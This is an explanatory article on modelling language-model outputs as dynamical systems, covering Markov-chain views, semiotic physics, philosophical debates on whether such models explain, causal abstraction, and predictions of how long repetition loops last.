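# Can behavioural dynamical models explain what language models output?

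## What is a behavioural dynamical model of a language model?

A behavioural dynamical model treats a trained language model as a system that moves from state to state as it produces text. Researchers build it from prompts, outputs and sometimes the probabilities of other words the language model could have produced, without using attention heads, neurons or weights. The idea comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes pendulums, planetary orbits and animal populations, and in which applying one rule repeatedly can make a system settle down, cycle or behave chaotically. Language models can be treated the same way because they also apply one fixed rule repeatedly.

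### The loop that produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context consists of all the tokens it receives when it predicts the next one, including those it has already written. From the context the network computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

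Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user or the provider sets. Suppose the vocabulary holds only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 2, the last token's probability rises to 0.19, and at 0.5, the first token's rises to 0.87. Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches always choosing the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

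The token that wins the draw joins the context, and the network computes again. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the loop in two lines:

yₙ₊₁ ~ softmax(z(sₙ) / T)
sₙ₊₁ = (sₙ, yₙ₊₁)

The context after n tokens is sₙ, and yₙ₊₁ is the new token. The weights stay fixed, so only the context changes from one step to the next.

It helps to distinguish the fixed function from the process that results from running it in a loop. In *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Nardo (2023) calls them "Static GPT" and "Dynamic GPT", after OpenAI's models, and points out that people only ever interact with the dynamic one. Nardo defends studying the process in its own right with a comparison to Stockfish, a chess program. Everything Stockfish does depends on the processor it runs on, but someone who studies the processor would not necessarily be the best person to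 predict Stockfish's moves.

Behavioural dynamical models use four terms from dynamical systems theory. A state is a summary of the past that is enough to predict, exactly or approximately, what comes next. A transition rule gives the next state, usually as a set of probabilities, from the current state and the latest token. A trajectory is the sequence of states that one run passes through. An attractor is a state, or a cycle of states, that the system tends to enter from many starting points and return to after small disturbances. The standard example is a text that has begun to repeat one phrase.

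Researchers also use the word "state" for something inside the network. Each layer computes a vector of internal activations for every token, and researchers call these vectors hidden states. The modeller constructs the states of a behavioural model, and they need not match the hidden states.

### An exact model, and why it is useless

A Markov chain is a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that every model with a limited context window is exactly a Markov chain if the state is the whole context. Nardo had described the same chain informally the year before. At each step, the model appends a token, and if the window is already full, the oldest token drops out.

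With a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens, there are 2 contexts of one token, 4 of two and 8 of three, so the chain has 14 states. From 01 the process can go to 010 or 011. At 011 the window is full, so the first 0 drops out and the next state is 110 or 111. The state 000 can follow itself. A table with 14 rows and 14 columns describes the chain, and each cell holds the probability of passing from the row's context to the column's. Each row has two cells above zero, because only two tokens can come next, so 28 of the 196 cells are above zero.

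Each of the six short contexts occurs at most once in a run, because a run can't return to a short context after its context has grown longer. Any of the eight full contexts can reach any other within three steps, because a softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero. The chain therefore has a single long-run distribution over contexts, regardless of the prompt.

To build this example, Zekri and colleagues trained a small network on 40 digits that followed a parity rule (the next digit is 0 if the last three have an even sum), then prompted it with the possible contexts and read off the table. In the long run, the network spent almost equal time in each context that had occurred in training. The chain reached this long-run distribution much more slowly at lower temperatures, taking about 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and about 300 at 1. At 0.2, it had still not done so after a million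 steps.

For a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of K, the number of states is V + V² + … + Vᴷ, and the last term is far larger than the rest combined. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048, which Nardo estimates gives roughly 10⁹⁶²⁸ full contexts. Zekri and colleagues count about 10⁹⁶³² nonzero cells in the table of transitions, and compare this with the 5 × 10¹¹ tokens in GPT-3's training text. Each additional token of window multiplies the number of contexts by the size of the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 100,000 and a window of a million tokens would give 10 to the power of five million contexts.

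At this size, even a proven bound on the chain's convergence has no practical use. Zekri and colleagues prove that after n steps the chain's probabilities lie within (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1) of their long-run values, where ε is the smallest probability with which any full context turns into any other in K steps. They illustrate the bound with ε set to one in a million. But ε cannot exceed 1/Vᴷ, because the probabilities of all the Vᴷ full contexts that could follow a given one add up to 1. This limit is one in eight for the toy model but about 10⁻⁹⁶²⁸ for GPT-3, so GPT-3's bound stays close to 1 for any number of steps that anyone could run.

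The exact chain gives the right probability for every token after every context, because each row of its table is a copy of what the network computes for that context. But we learn nothing new from it, because we can only fill in a row by running the network, and we can't use one row to work out the next. The Markov property doesn't distinguish language models either, since any process is a Markov chain if its state includes its entire history. The network, with its billions of weights, is already a vastly compressed version of the table, so a behavioural model is useful only if it is much simpler than the network.

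The exact chain is also hard to reconcile with talk of attractors. If we leave out the deletion of old tokens, as Farid does, the context grows at every step and the process never returns to an earlier state, so strictly speaking it cannot loop. Only the recent part of the text loops. Claims about attractors in generated text are therefore claims about some reduced description, even when a paper doesn't mention one.

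### Replacing the context with something smaller

Nardo uses a thought experiment to show how a reduction could work. Suppose GPT-3's window contains a random string of 0s and 1s. The next token will be 0 or 1 with about equal probability, and after the oldest token drops out, the window again contains such a string. There are about 10⁶¹⁶ of these strings, but a reader who only wants to know what kind of text comes next can treat them all as one state.

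Such a merger is exact if it meets two requirements. Let φ be a function that maps each context to a smaller description. Then φ(s) can serve as the state if any two contexts s and s′ with φ(s) = φ(s′) give the same probabilities for the next token and, for each possible next token, lead to the same new value of φ. The second requirement is harder to meet. In the parity example, the parity of the last three digits determines the next digit, but it cannot serve as the state because the current parity and the next digit do not determine the new parity. The contexts 000 and 110 both have an even sum, so a 0 follows each of them. The context 000 then remains 000, while 110 becomes 100, whose sum is odd, so the two runs differ in the digit that follows.

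No small description of a real language model is likely to meet the condition exactly, so every useful model is an approximation, and its builder must first choose what to keep from the context. The oldest choice is to keep the last few tokens. Teaching material from the University of Cambridge rewrites the trigram model, which draws each word based on the two before it, as a Markov chain whose state is that pair of words. When a new word arrives, the older of the two drops out. The transition probabilities come from counting word sequences in a body of text. With 50,000 tokens, this state has 2.5 billion possible values, far fewer than 10⁹⁶²⁸, but it leaves out every word before the last two.

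A second option is to pass the text through an embedding model, a separate network that turns passages into vectors so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. The state is then the text's vector, which leaves out any information the embedding model doesn't encode, such as the exact wording of an instruction. We can reduce the state further to a single number, the distance between the current text and a reference, such as the original prompt or the same conversation run from a slightly different start. This distance is easy to measure and plot, but two texts can be equally far from the reference and have nothing else in common.

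The state can also be a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the hidden situations that could lie behind the text. In Nardo's toy model, the network behaves as if it were estimating the probability that the speaker is friendly rather than pretending to be, and this single probability replaces the context window. Finally, a modeller who can see logits can record how they respond to a given context and compress the record into a short vector. The outputs determine what this vector contains, whereas an embedding or a set of hypotheses comes from the modeller's prior ideas about what matters in text.

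### Semiotic physics

An early attempt at such a theory appeared in January 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. It grew out of a seminar on simulator theory, a proposal by a writer known as janus that a language model is best seen as a simulator of text, and the characters in the text as its products. Jan K and other seminar members used the name semiotic physics for the study of the laws governing how signs follow one another in a model's output. They wanted to know why a model writes one completion rather than another, which properties of a text predict how it will continue, and how to influence those properties. They considered it merely descriptive to say that a model produced a token because the softmax gave it a high probability.

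Their definitions follow the loop closely. A token is a state and a sequence of tokens is a trajectory. The transition rule maps a trajectory to a probability distribution over the next token, a sampling procedure picks one, and an "evolution operator" appends it. Two more functions connect text with meaning. One maps a text to a point in a semantic space, which they expected ordinary embedding software to do, and the other measures the distance between two points. This distance let them borrow the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which two trajectories that start close together move apart. When the exponent is negative, similar contexts lead to similar completions, and the post calls the sequence an attractor sequence. When it is positive, a small change in the prompt leads to a very different completion, and the sequence is chaotic. An absorbing sequence is one that the model cannot easily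 leave.

The post's one experiment used ada, an early OpenAI model, to generate a series of coin flips as the tokens 0 and 1, with the probability of every other token set to zero. The coin was unfair, with sequences ending in 0 much more often than in 1, and its flips depended on one another. Any particular sequence of n fair flips has probability 2⁻ⁿ, which for twenty flips is about one in a million. The most likely sequence from ada was an unbroken run of 0s, and its probability fell far more slowly as the sequence grew, because after four or five 0s the model gave the next 0 a probability close to 1. If that probability were 0.99 at every flip, a run of twenty would have a probability of 0.82. The effect is large and fits what others have seen in repetitive text, but it comes from a single model in an artificial setting. The post used the experiment to illustrate its vocabulary and did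 not fit a model to some of the flips to predict the rest.

The theory's first proposition was about what the post calls token bridges, sequences that begin with one given token and end with another. Originally, the proposition was that a bridge's probability always falls as the bridge gets longer, and falls to zero in the limit. Readers soon found that both parts were wrong. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 is longer than 1, 2, 3, 5 but surely more probable, because a long bridge can make its last token almost inevitable. The limit need not be zero either, because a product of infinitely many numbers below 1 can be positive. For example, if a model that has written n zeros writes another with probability 1 − 1/(n + 1)², the chance that it goes on writing zeros for ever after the first is exactly one half.

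The February 2023 revision repaired the proposition by weakening its claim and adding an assumption. The proposition now compares a sequence only with the same sequence plus further tokens. It assumes that there is some fixed ε above zero such that, with negligible exceptions, no token has a probability above 1 − ε. The probability of a sequence of B tokens is then at most (1 − ε)ᴮ, which goes to zero as B grows. Jan K concedes in the revised text that a real model in a strong loop might break the assumption. In theory, the assumption holds for a model with a finite window and a softmax, because there are only finitely many contexts and none gives any token a probability of exactly 1. But ε may be so small that the proposition doesn't help predict how long a loop will last.

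The second proposition still fails after the revision. It says that for long bridges the total probability of all the routes between two tokens shrinks at the same exponential rate as the probability of the single most likely route. A fair coin is a counterexample. Every route of B flips has probability 2⁻ᴮ, but the number of routes doubles with each flip, so their total probability is the same at every length. The proof discards all routes except the best because each of them is less likely, but there are exponentially many of them, so their combined probability can still matter. Ada's coin appeared to support the proposition only because ada gets stuck in runs of 0s, where each further 0 has probability close to 1. The probability of the best route and the total therefore both shrink at a rate near zero.

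### What is the state?

The longest argument in the comments was about the decision to call a single token the state. Jan K defended it as mathematically cleaner and compared it with mechanics, where a body's position is still its position even if its motion also depends on the direction it came from. But this comparison counts against his choice, because in mechanics the state of such a body includes its velocity as well as its position, since position alone doesn't determine what happens next. The coin experiment also counts against it, because the last token is not enough when a coin's flips depend on the history of earlier flips.

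Several readers wanted the state to be the whole text, as in the exact Markov chain. That is correct, but it brings back the problem of the enormous table. Others thought the text was the wrong kind of thing to be the state. One of them imagined a story about a princess whose dress is never mentioned. The dress still has some colour in the situation the story describes, so the text is at most a rendering of that situation. Perhaps the model carries forward a set of possible situations and narrows it when someone asks about the dress. But the same reader found it unclear what would happen if the dress was already blue in the story and the user called it red.

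The same commenter gave a better example. For a record of someone tossing a coin, the latest toss is all the state one needs. For a record of someone writing out the digits of pi, the latest digit doesn't help predict the next one. The full string is enough, and so is a count of the digits so far, even though the count appears nowhere in the text. The state could therefore be the latest token, the text or the unwritten situation, depending on the process. The sensible test of a proposed state is whether it predicts the continuation and can update itself, and how small it is.

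Another reader doubted the whole approach. In physics, repeatedly applying simple laws produces complicated patterns, which is why the patterns are worth studying. In a language model, the law is a single pass through the network, which is already complicated, and repeating it may not add much. This objection is serious, but its force depends on how much of the computation happens within one pass and how much across the text. The reader granted that long written chains of reasoning would shift the balance toward the text. Semiotic physics could not yet answer the questions it began with, as its authors admitted.

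### Models of outputs and models of hidden states

Research on "language models as dynamical systems" varies in what it treats as time, and Farid distinguishes three clocks. The first is depth. A token's hidden state x passes through the network's layers, and each layer adds something to it, xˡ⁺¹ = xˡ + fˡ(xˡ). The second is training, during which the weights change. The third is generation, which advances one step per token, and each step includes a complete run through the layers. Behavioural models use only the generation clock, so much of this research is about something else. An attractor in depth has little in common with an attractor in text besides the name. Farid also notes that attractors in depth are doubtful, because a network has between 6 and about 100 layers, too few for the process to have long-run behaviour.

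Behavioural and non-behavioural models are easiest to confuse when both track change as the text is generated. One researcher might record the final layer's hidden state after every token and fit a rule that predicts the next vector from the present one. Another might embed each sentence of the output with separate software and fit a rule of the same form to those vectors. The equations may be identical, but only the second model is behavioural, since anyone who can read the output can build it. The first requires access to the network's internals, which the makers of most commercial models do not give. Logits count as behavioural because they are the last thing the network computes before sampling a token, and some providers release them, or probabilities derived from them, along with the text.

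## What would make such a model an explanation?

A behavioural model could predict a language model's outputs well even if nothing in it corresponded to any part of the network. It is not obvious whether such a model would explain the outputs or only describe them. Philosophers of neuroscience have debated the same question about models of the brain, often using the example of an equation that describes how people move two fingers.

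### Two fingers and one equation

When people wag their index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, one finger bends while the other straightens. Researchers call this pattern anti-phase. If people speed up, their fingers involuntarily switch at a certain rate to the in-phase pattern, in which both bend and straighten together. People who begin in phase stay in phase at every speed, and people whose fingers have switched do not switch back when they slow down.

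Haken, Kelso and Bunz published a model of this behaviour in 1985, and Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, work through its consequences. The state is a single number, the relative phase φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 in phase and π, or half a cycle, in anti-phase. The transition rule is

φ̇ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where φ̇ is the speed at which φ changes. Which patterns are stable depends only on the ratio k = b/a, and k falls as the fingers move faster. In suitable units of time, the rule becomes φ̇ = −sin φ − 2k sin 2φ.

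To find out whether anti-phase is stable, let φ = π + δ, where δ is a small disturbance. Then sin φ is about −δ and sin 2φ is about 2δ, so

δ̇ ≈ (1 − 4k)δ

If k is above 0.25, the bracket is negative and the disturbance dies away. If k is below 0.25, the disturbance grows and the fingers leave anti-phase. The same calculation around φ = 0 gives δ̇ ≈ −(1 + 4k)δ, so disturbances of the in-phase pattern always die away. The system therefore has two attractors at low speeds and one at high speeds. Slowing down again brings the anti-phase attractor back, but the fingers stay in phase.

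Haken, Kelso and Bunz chose the equation to produce this behaviour, so the fit is weak evidence that the equation is right. Fuchs and Kelso write that a model has little value if it only reproduces what its builders put into it. The equation's other consequences provide stronger evidence. The time a small disturbance takes to die away is proportional to 1/(4k − 1), so it is ten times as long at k = 0.3 as at k = 0.75. Experimenters confirmed this slowing by perturbing the movement at different speeds and timing the recovery. They also found, as the theory predicts, that random variation in the phase grows near the threshold and sometimes switches the fingers to the in-phase pattern early. For limbs with different natural frequencies, such as an arm and a leg, the equation has an added constant term. The stable phases should then drift away from 0 and π as the movement speeds up, and experimenters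 observed this drift too.

None of this refers to the brain. Zednik (2011) points out in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation* that φ and b/a both stand for observable features of the movement. Fuchs and Kelso can derive the equation from a more detailed model with one oscillator for each finger, but these oscillators still describe only how the fingers move. Several different couplings between the oscillators also lead to the same equation for φ, so we can't infer from the equation what connects the two fingers. Słowiński, Al-Ramadhani and Tsaneva-Atanasova (2020), in *Neurologically Motivated Coupling Functions in Models of Motor Coordination*, later came closer to describing the mechanism by studying a neurologically motivated coupling that includes time delays and feedback.

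### The demand for a mechanism

In this debate, a mechanism consists of a system's parts, what they do, and the organisation through which they produce the phenomenon. When a neuron fires, for example, sodium channels open and sodium rushes in, which raises the voltage. Potassium channels then open and potassium flows out, which lowers it again. Kaplan and Craver argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011) that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto those of the mechanism. The model's variables must correspond to the parts or to their activities, properties and organisation, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the parts.

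Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, quotes a passage in which Kaplan accepts a model as an explanation if at least one of its variables corresponds to an identifiable part of the mechanism and at least one dependency between variables corresponds to a causal relation. Kaplan and Craver also hold that adding more of the relevant detail improves an explanation. The finger equation doesn't meet even this minimal requirement, so on their view it describes and predicts the movement but doesn't explain it.

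Kaplan and Craver's case against treating prediction as explanation draws on old objections to Carl Hempel. He held that we explain an event when we deduce it from a law and some initial conditions, which makes explaining an event much the same as predicting it. *In Defense of Dynamical Explanation* (Nolen, 2013) reviews the counterexamples that Kaplan and Craver use. A barometer reading predicts a storm but does not explain it. We can work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Adding irrelevant detail also spoils an explanation without making the prediction less accurate.

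Nolen answers that these everyday cases are a poor guide to scientific models, which researchers may fit to one set of data and then use to predict another. Such models are more elaborate, but a barometer also predicts storms that nobody had seen when it was built. The cases differ more clearly in what happens when someone intervenes. Forcing the barometer's needle down doesn't cause a storm, and stretching the shadow with a lower lamp doesn't change the flagpole. But if someone moves their fingers faster, the fingers do switch. The counterexamples therefore count against models that only track correlations, whereas the finger equation also predicts the effect of an intervention.

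Craver, whom Zednik quotes, replies that a model built from observable quantities can answer some questions about what would have happened if things had been different. But it doesn't show why the relations hold, so it can't show when they would stop holding. The finger equation applies to coupled oscillators, but we can't tell from the equation whether a new system is a pair of coupled oscillators. We probably could from an account of the nerves and muscles. Likewise, someone who has fitted a behavioural model to one version of a language model can't tell from the behavioural model alone whether it will still fit after the next round of training.

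### Explanations that leave the parts out

Chemero and Silberstein (2008) use a different standard in *After the Philosophy of Mind*. They hold that a model is a sufficient explanation if it accurately describes the observed phenomena and predicts what would have happened in different circumstances. In their example, an experiment by Oullier and colleagues, two people sat facing each other and moved their fingers up and down at a comfortable rate. Their movements were out of phase while their eyes were shut, fell into step when they opened their eyes, and drifted apart when they shut them again. The experimenters could model this with one parameter, whether the eyes were open, without having to trace the effect of light from finger to retina to muscle.

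Chemero and Silberstein also doubt that there will always be a mechanism to find. The usual method is to break a system's behaviour into simpler operations and then locate each operation in a part. This works for linear systems, which can be split into independent subsystems. It can fail when the parts interact nonlinearly and their activity is highly correlated, because then no part's role can be described without the others. They leave open whether the brain is such a system. They recommend pluralism, since a dynamical and a mechanistic explanation of the same system may both be warranted, each suited to different questions.

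Ross finds this defence incomplete because its supporters kept citing predictive success without offering another clear sense in which their models explain. One candidate is interventionism, the view that to explain something is to cite factors that would change it if someone changed them. Meyer (2024) builds an account of dynamical explanation on this view and argues that dynamical causes do not always reduce to mechanisms. On this view, small parts have no priority over large ones, so the speed of the fingers can be as good a cause as the firing of a neuron. Kaplan and Craver also use interventionism to define causal relations, which makes it hard for them to reject the finger equation on causal grounds alone. They can still object that the equation gives no account of why the intervention works.

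Ross's own argument is instead about why neurons with different molecular make-ups behave alike. In 1948 Alan Hodgkin injected current into nerve cells from crabs and found that some of them, which he called class I, start firing very slowly and speed up as the current increases. Class II cells start firing abruptly at a higher frequency. Neuroscientists have since found class I behaviour in crustaceans, rats and most neurons of the mammalian cortex, although these cells differ greatly in their molecular make-up. There are more than 100 kinds of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically uses over a dozen types of channel. A list of the channels in one cell may explain that cell's behaviour, but it can't explain why cells with other channels behave the same way.

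Ermentrout and Kopell supplied the missing piece in 1986. They proved that every model in a broad family, whose members all begin firing through the same kind of bifurcation (a change in which attractors appear or vanish), can be transformed into one equation:

θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r

Here θ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle and r represents the input current. If r is below zero, there is a value of θ at which θ′ is zero, and the neuron rests there. If r is above zero, θ keeps going round, and each turn is one spike. A turn takes π/√r units of time, so the firing rate is proportional to √r and rises smoothly from zero, as Hodgkin observed. No variable in the equation stands for a channel or any other part of the neuron.

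Ross calls this a minimal-model explanation, a term from the philosopher Robert Batterman's work on physics. She concedes that the equation on its own might only describe the cells. The explanation consists of the equation and the proof that the differences between cells drop out when we simplify their models in a principled way. Her argument succeeds against the claim that every explanation in neuroscience must map onto parts. But it gives behavioural modellers limited support, because the simplification starts from models of the cells' internal workings. Language models with different sizes and training data may also behave alike. Fitting the same small model to all of them would establish the similarity, but we would still have to show why the differences between the networks don't matter.

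Gervais (2015), in *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science*, notes that mechanists want to keep dynamical models and deny only that such models explain without a commitment to some mechanism. A more ambitious form of mechanism holds that all dynamical explanation is mechanistic. On this view, differential equations are well suited to describing how a mechanism's activities unfold in time, and they explain when scientists use them for that purpose. An equation with no known mechanism is still useful, because researchers can use it to work out what kind of mechanism to look for. Gervais accepts that modellers can often make a dynamical model mechanistic by linking its variables to parts of a mechanism, but he argues that some models explain without this step because they give scientists understanding. He admits that understanding may not be enough.

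### From brains to language models

Zednik's examples of mechanistic explanation include an early language model. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word of English sentences, and looked for the main directions of variation in its hidden layer. He found that the network identified whether a noun was singular or plural, whether it was the subject or the object, and whether a verb needed, allowed or ruled out a direct object. No single unit performed any of these operations, since each was a pattern across the whole layer. Zednik still counts this as finding a mechanism, because the operations take place in the network that produces the predictions. So a variable in a behavioural model need not match one neuron to meet the mechanists' requirement.

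Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, applies the mechanist standard to current models. Its researchers explain an output by identifying the components inside the network that caused it and how they interact. By that standard, a behavioural model is itself something to be explained.

The case for detail is weaker for language models than for brains, however, because much of the brain's mechanism is unknown, whereas the developers of a language model can list every weight and multiplication. The full list maps perfectly onto the mechanism, but nobody would accept it as an explanation of why a model keeps repeating a sentence. Kaplan and Craver ask only for relevant detail, and we cannot tell from the list which details are relevant. Anyone who wants to understand a large network therefore has to simplify it, and still has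 to establish which simplifications are true of the network.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can study a system that processes information. At the computational level, we ask what function the system computes and why. At the algorithmic level, we ask what representations it uses and what steps it takes. At the implementational level, we ask what physical parts carry out those steps. For example, a shop till computes sums, but it may use binary or decimal and be made of cogs or transistors. For a language model, the corresponding questions are which next-token probabilities it gives after each context, what information it keeps and updates to arrive at them, and which weights and attention heads carry out those steps.

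A modeller can use the same behavioural model to make claims at different levels. Suppose the model's state is a set of probabilities for what kind of person is speaking. The modeller may be making only the computational claim that the network's outputs match those of someone who weighs these possibilities, or the algorithmic claim that the network stores such probabilities and updates them with each token. Researchers could refute the algorithmic claim by looking inside the network, even if the behavioural model fitted the outputs perfectly.

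### Swapping an intermediate value

Causal abstraction is a formal way to test an algorithmic claim. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if changes to its variables have the same effects as matching changes to the network's activations. The earlier parity rule, which gives 0 after three digits with an even sum, makes a small example. Here is one way to compute it:

P = parity of the first two digits
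output = parity of P and the third digit

The inputs 000 and 011 both have an even sum, so the output is 0 for each. P is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second. If we run the algorithm on 000 but replace P with its value from 011, the third digit is still 0, so the output is the parity of 1 and 0. This is 1, which neither input gives by itself.

To test a network, a researcher picks a set of activations that might carry P. She runs the network on 011 and records those activations, then runs it on 000 with the recorded activations pasted in. The algorithm predicts that the output will change to 1. If the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions for all 64 ordered pairs of the eight possible inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for these inputs and this kind of swap.

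A rival algorithm could compute Q, the parity of the last two digits, and then combine it with the first digit. It gives the same output as the other algorithm for all eight inputs, so ordinary prompting can't tell them apart, but the swap can. Q is 0 for 011, so pasting it into the run on 000 leaves the output at 0, whereas under the other algorithm the swap changes the output to 1. The swap can mislead if the researcher searches too freely for activations that give the desired result, so she should choose them on some inputs and test them on others.

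Causal abstraction lets researchers test Kaplan and Craver's requirement by experiment. It also allows much of the simplification that the dynamicists want, since P may correspond to a pattern across thousands of activations and the algorithm can ignore everything else. For a behavioural dynamical model, researchers would swap the state. If they transplant it from one context into another, the text should continue as the transition rule predicts.

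### Is the rule too complicated?

One objection is that a language model's rule is already complicated, so repeating it may add little. This objection applies to every behavioural model, including semiotic physics. The finger equation is a counterexample to the general argument, because it shows that a complicated rule can have simple consequences. Fuchs and Kelso stress that human movement involves hundreds of muscles, tendons and joints, and yet one variable is enough to predict when the fingers will switch. Haken attributes this to the parts of such a system constraining one another, so that a few collective variables come to govern the rest. Language models may not work this way, but experiments can test whether they do.

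So the objection fails wherever a much simpler rule reproduces the behaviour. For example, a rule that only counts the current run of 0s would capture most of how ada's coin flips got stuck. The objection is much stronger for a long proof or a legal argument, where the next word may depend on almost anything in the context and the smallest accurate rule may be nearly as large as the network. In cases in between, a simple rule might predict whether a conversation will change its subject without predicting any of the words. This would answer the objection for the conversation's subject but not for its wording.

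### Four tests

To test prediction on held-out cases, the modeller fits the states and the transition rule to some prompts or conversations and predicts others. The predictions should beat a crude guess, such as that the next state will be the same as the present one. To test prediction under intervention, the modeller predicts the effect of a deliberate change, such as deleting a repeated phrase or raising the temperature, before making it. Economy is measured by comparing the number of states and fitted parameters with the size of the network and the amount of data. To test correspondence with internal variables, the modeller checks whether the network's activations encode the states, and whether changing the encoded states changes the output as the dynamical model predicts.

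The philosophers disagree about which of these tests an explanation has to pass.

| Position | Held-out prediction | Prediction under intervention | Economy | Internal correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and Craver | Never enough | Required, because the model must capture causal relations between parts | Not required, and more relevant detail is better | Required, at least in part |
| Chemero and Silberstein | Required | Required | A mark of a good model | Not required |
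| Ross | Required for the shared pattern, not for each system's details | Not what makes the model explanatory | Required, because the model must leave out what differs between systems | Not required, but someone must show why the differences don't matter |

Chemero and Silberstein would consider a behavioural model that passed every test except correspondence an explanation, while Kaplan and Craver would consider it a description. The disagreement is substantive because a rival model with different states might fit the same outputs equally well, and the two models' predictions could differ once someone retrained the network or altered its activations.

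## Can loops in generated text be predicted?

The simplest attractor in generated text is a repetition loop, in which a language model writes the same phrase again and again, often until it reaches its length limit. Looser cycles appear when a program feeds a model's whole output back to it as the next input. Researchers can now predict fairly well how long a repetition loop will last and what will end it, but not when one will start.

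### The chance of leaving a loop

Suppose that a model is in a loop and that only two tokens compete at each step, the one that continues the loop and one rival. If the loop token's logit is higher by D, the softmax gives the chance of leaving at that step as

1 / (1 + exp(D/T)) ≈ exp(−D/T)

The approximation is good when D is several times larger than the temperature T. For D = 8, the chance of leaving is about 1 in 3,000 at T = 1 and 1 in 56 at T = 2.

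The chance of staying in the loop for N steps is then about exp(−N exp(−D/T)). Escape becomes likely when N exp(−D/T), the expected number of exits, reaches 1. Solving for the temperature gives

T ≈ D / ln N

At this temperature, the text has a 63% chance of leaving the loop within N steps. For D = 8, the temperature is 1.74 when N = 100 and 0.87 when N = 10,000. At 0.87, the same loop would have about a 1% chance of breaking in the first 100 steps.

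Farid takes this model from physics, where a factor of the form exp(−D/T) governs how fast chemical reactions happen and how fast randomly knocked particles escape from a well. Physicists call this the Arrhenius law, and D is the height of the barrier. The law is exact for language models because the softmax has the same mathematical form as the probabilities of a physical system's energy states. But any program that samples from a softmax obeys the law, whatever its logits are, so the law is not a discovery about language models.

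A real loop contains several tokens, and each has thousands of alternatives. The chance of staying in the loop at one step is 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of exp(−gap/T) over all the alternatives, and each gap is the loop token's logit minus the alternative's. Multiplying these chances over the loop's tokens gives the chance of staying for a whole cycle. At low temperatures, the chance of escape depends mostly on the smallest gap in the cycle, and the two-token formula applies with that gap as D. We know the text in advance as long as the model stays in the loop, so one greedy run provides all the logits we need to compute the chance of escape at any temperature.

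Farid ran GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters, on 40 short prompts with greedy decoding. In each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop, typically 22 or 23 tokens long. A plot of the logarithm of the escape probability against 1/T should be a line with slope −D. At low temperatures, the median difference between the slopes and the measured gaps was 7% in GPT-2 and 6% in Pythia-160M. This confirms that the approximation works, but it is weak evidence for the theory because the slopes and the gaps come from the same logits.

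### How the gap grows

The empirical part of the theory is how the gap changes as a loop continues, which the softmax doesn't determine. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap rose from 0.36 in a loop's second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. With a single rival and a temperature of 0.5, the chance of leaving at the weakest step would fall from about 1 in 3 in the second cycle to about 1 in 1,400 in the twentieth. The gap was larger in the sixth cycle than in the second for all 36 GPT-2 loops that lasted long enough to compare, and for 35 of 37 in Pythia-160M.

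Whether a model could stay in a loop for ever depends on how the gap grows. The chance of never leaving is above zero only if the chances of leaving in each cycle add up to a finite number. Farid works out three cases, where c is the number of the cycle:

| Growth of the gap | Chance of leaving in cycle c | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| By a fixed amount b each cycle | Shrinks like exp(−bc/T) | The text may never leave, at any temperature |
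| Like γ ln c | Shrinks like c to the power −γ/T | The text may never leave if T is below γ |
| Levels off at a value D | Approaches a constant above zero | The text always leaves in the end, but the wait grows like exp(D/T) |

A curve that levels off fitted best for 21 of the 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of the 37 Pythia-160M loops, and the rest were split between the other two laws. The typical final gap was about 4, and the loops approached it within a few cycles. However, each run was only 320 tokens long, enough for at most 14 cycles of a typical loop, so it is hard to distinguish a gap that has stopped growing from one that is still growing slowly.

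Longer measurements suggest that slow growth is common. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, repeated sentences up to 200 times in the contexts of eleven newer models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They tracked the log-odds of the loop token against all other tokens combined. The log-odds rose steeply over the first few repetitions and, in most of the models, were still rising slowly at the end. In three models they dipped slightly after 60 to 110 repetitions. Treating the gap as levelling off is therefore a reasonable approximation over a few dozen cycles, but we can't infer from it what would happen in a very long text.

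### How well the model predicts escape

Farid turned the theory into a small predictive model that describes each loop with three numbers: the first gap, the final gap and the number of cycles the gap takes to get close to its final value. A fourth number, shared by all the loops of one language model, represents how many chances there are to leave the loop in each cycle. The small model predicts the temperature at which a loop has an even chance of surviving a given number of cycles. Compared with a calculation from all the logits, its typical error was 9% to 25% for 4 to 256 cycles, and 30% to 50% for a single cycle.

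The median temperature fell slowly with text length, as the theory predicts. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. The simplest version of the theory, which counts only the closest rival, ranked the loops well but overestimated these temperatures by a median of 37% in GPT-2 and 39% in Pythia-160M. Around a temperature of 0.5, many weaker rivals together account for a large share of the exits.

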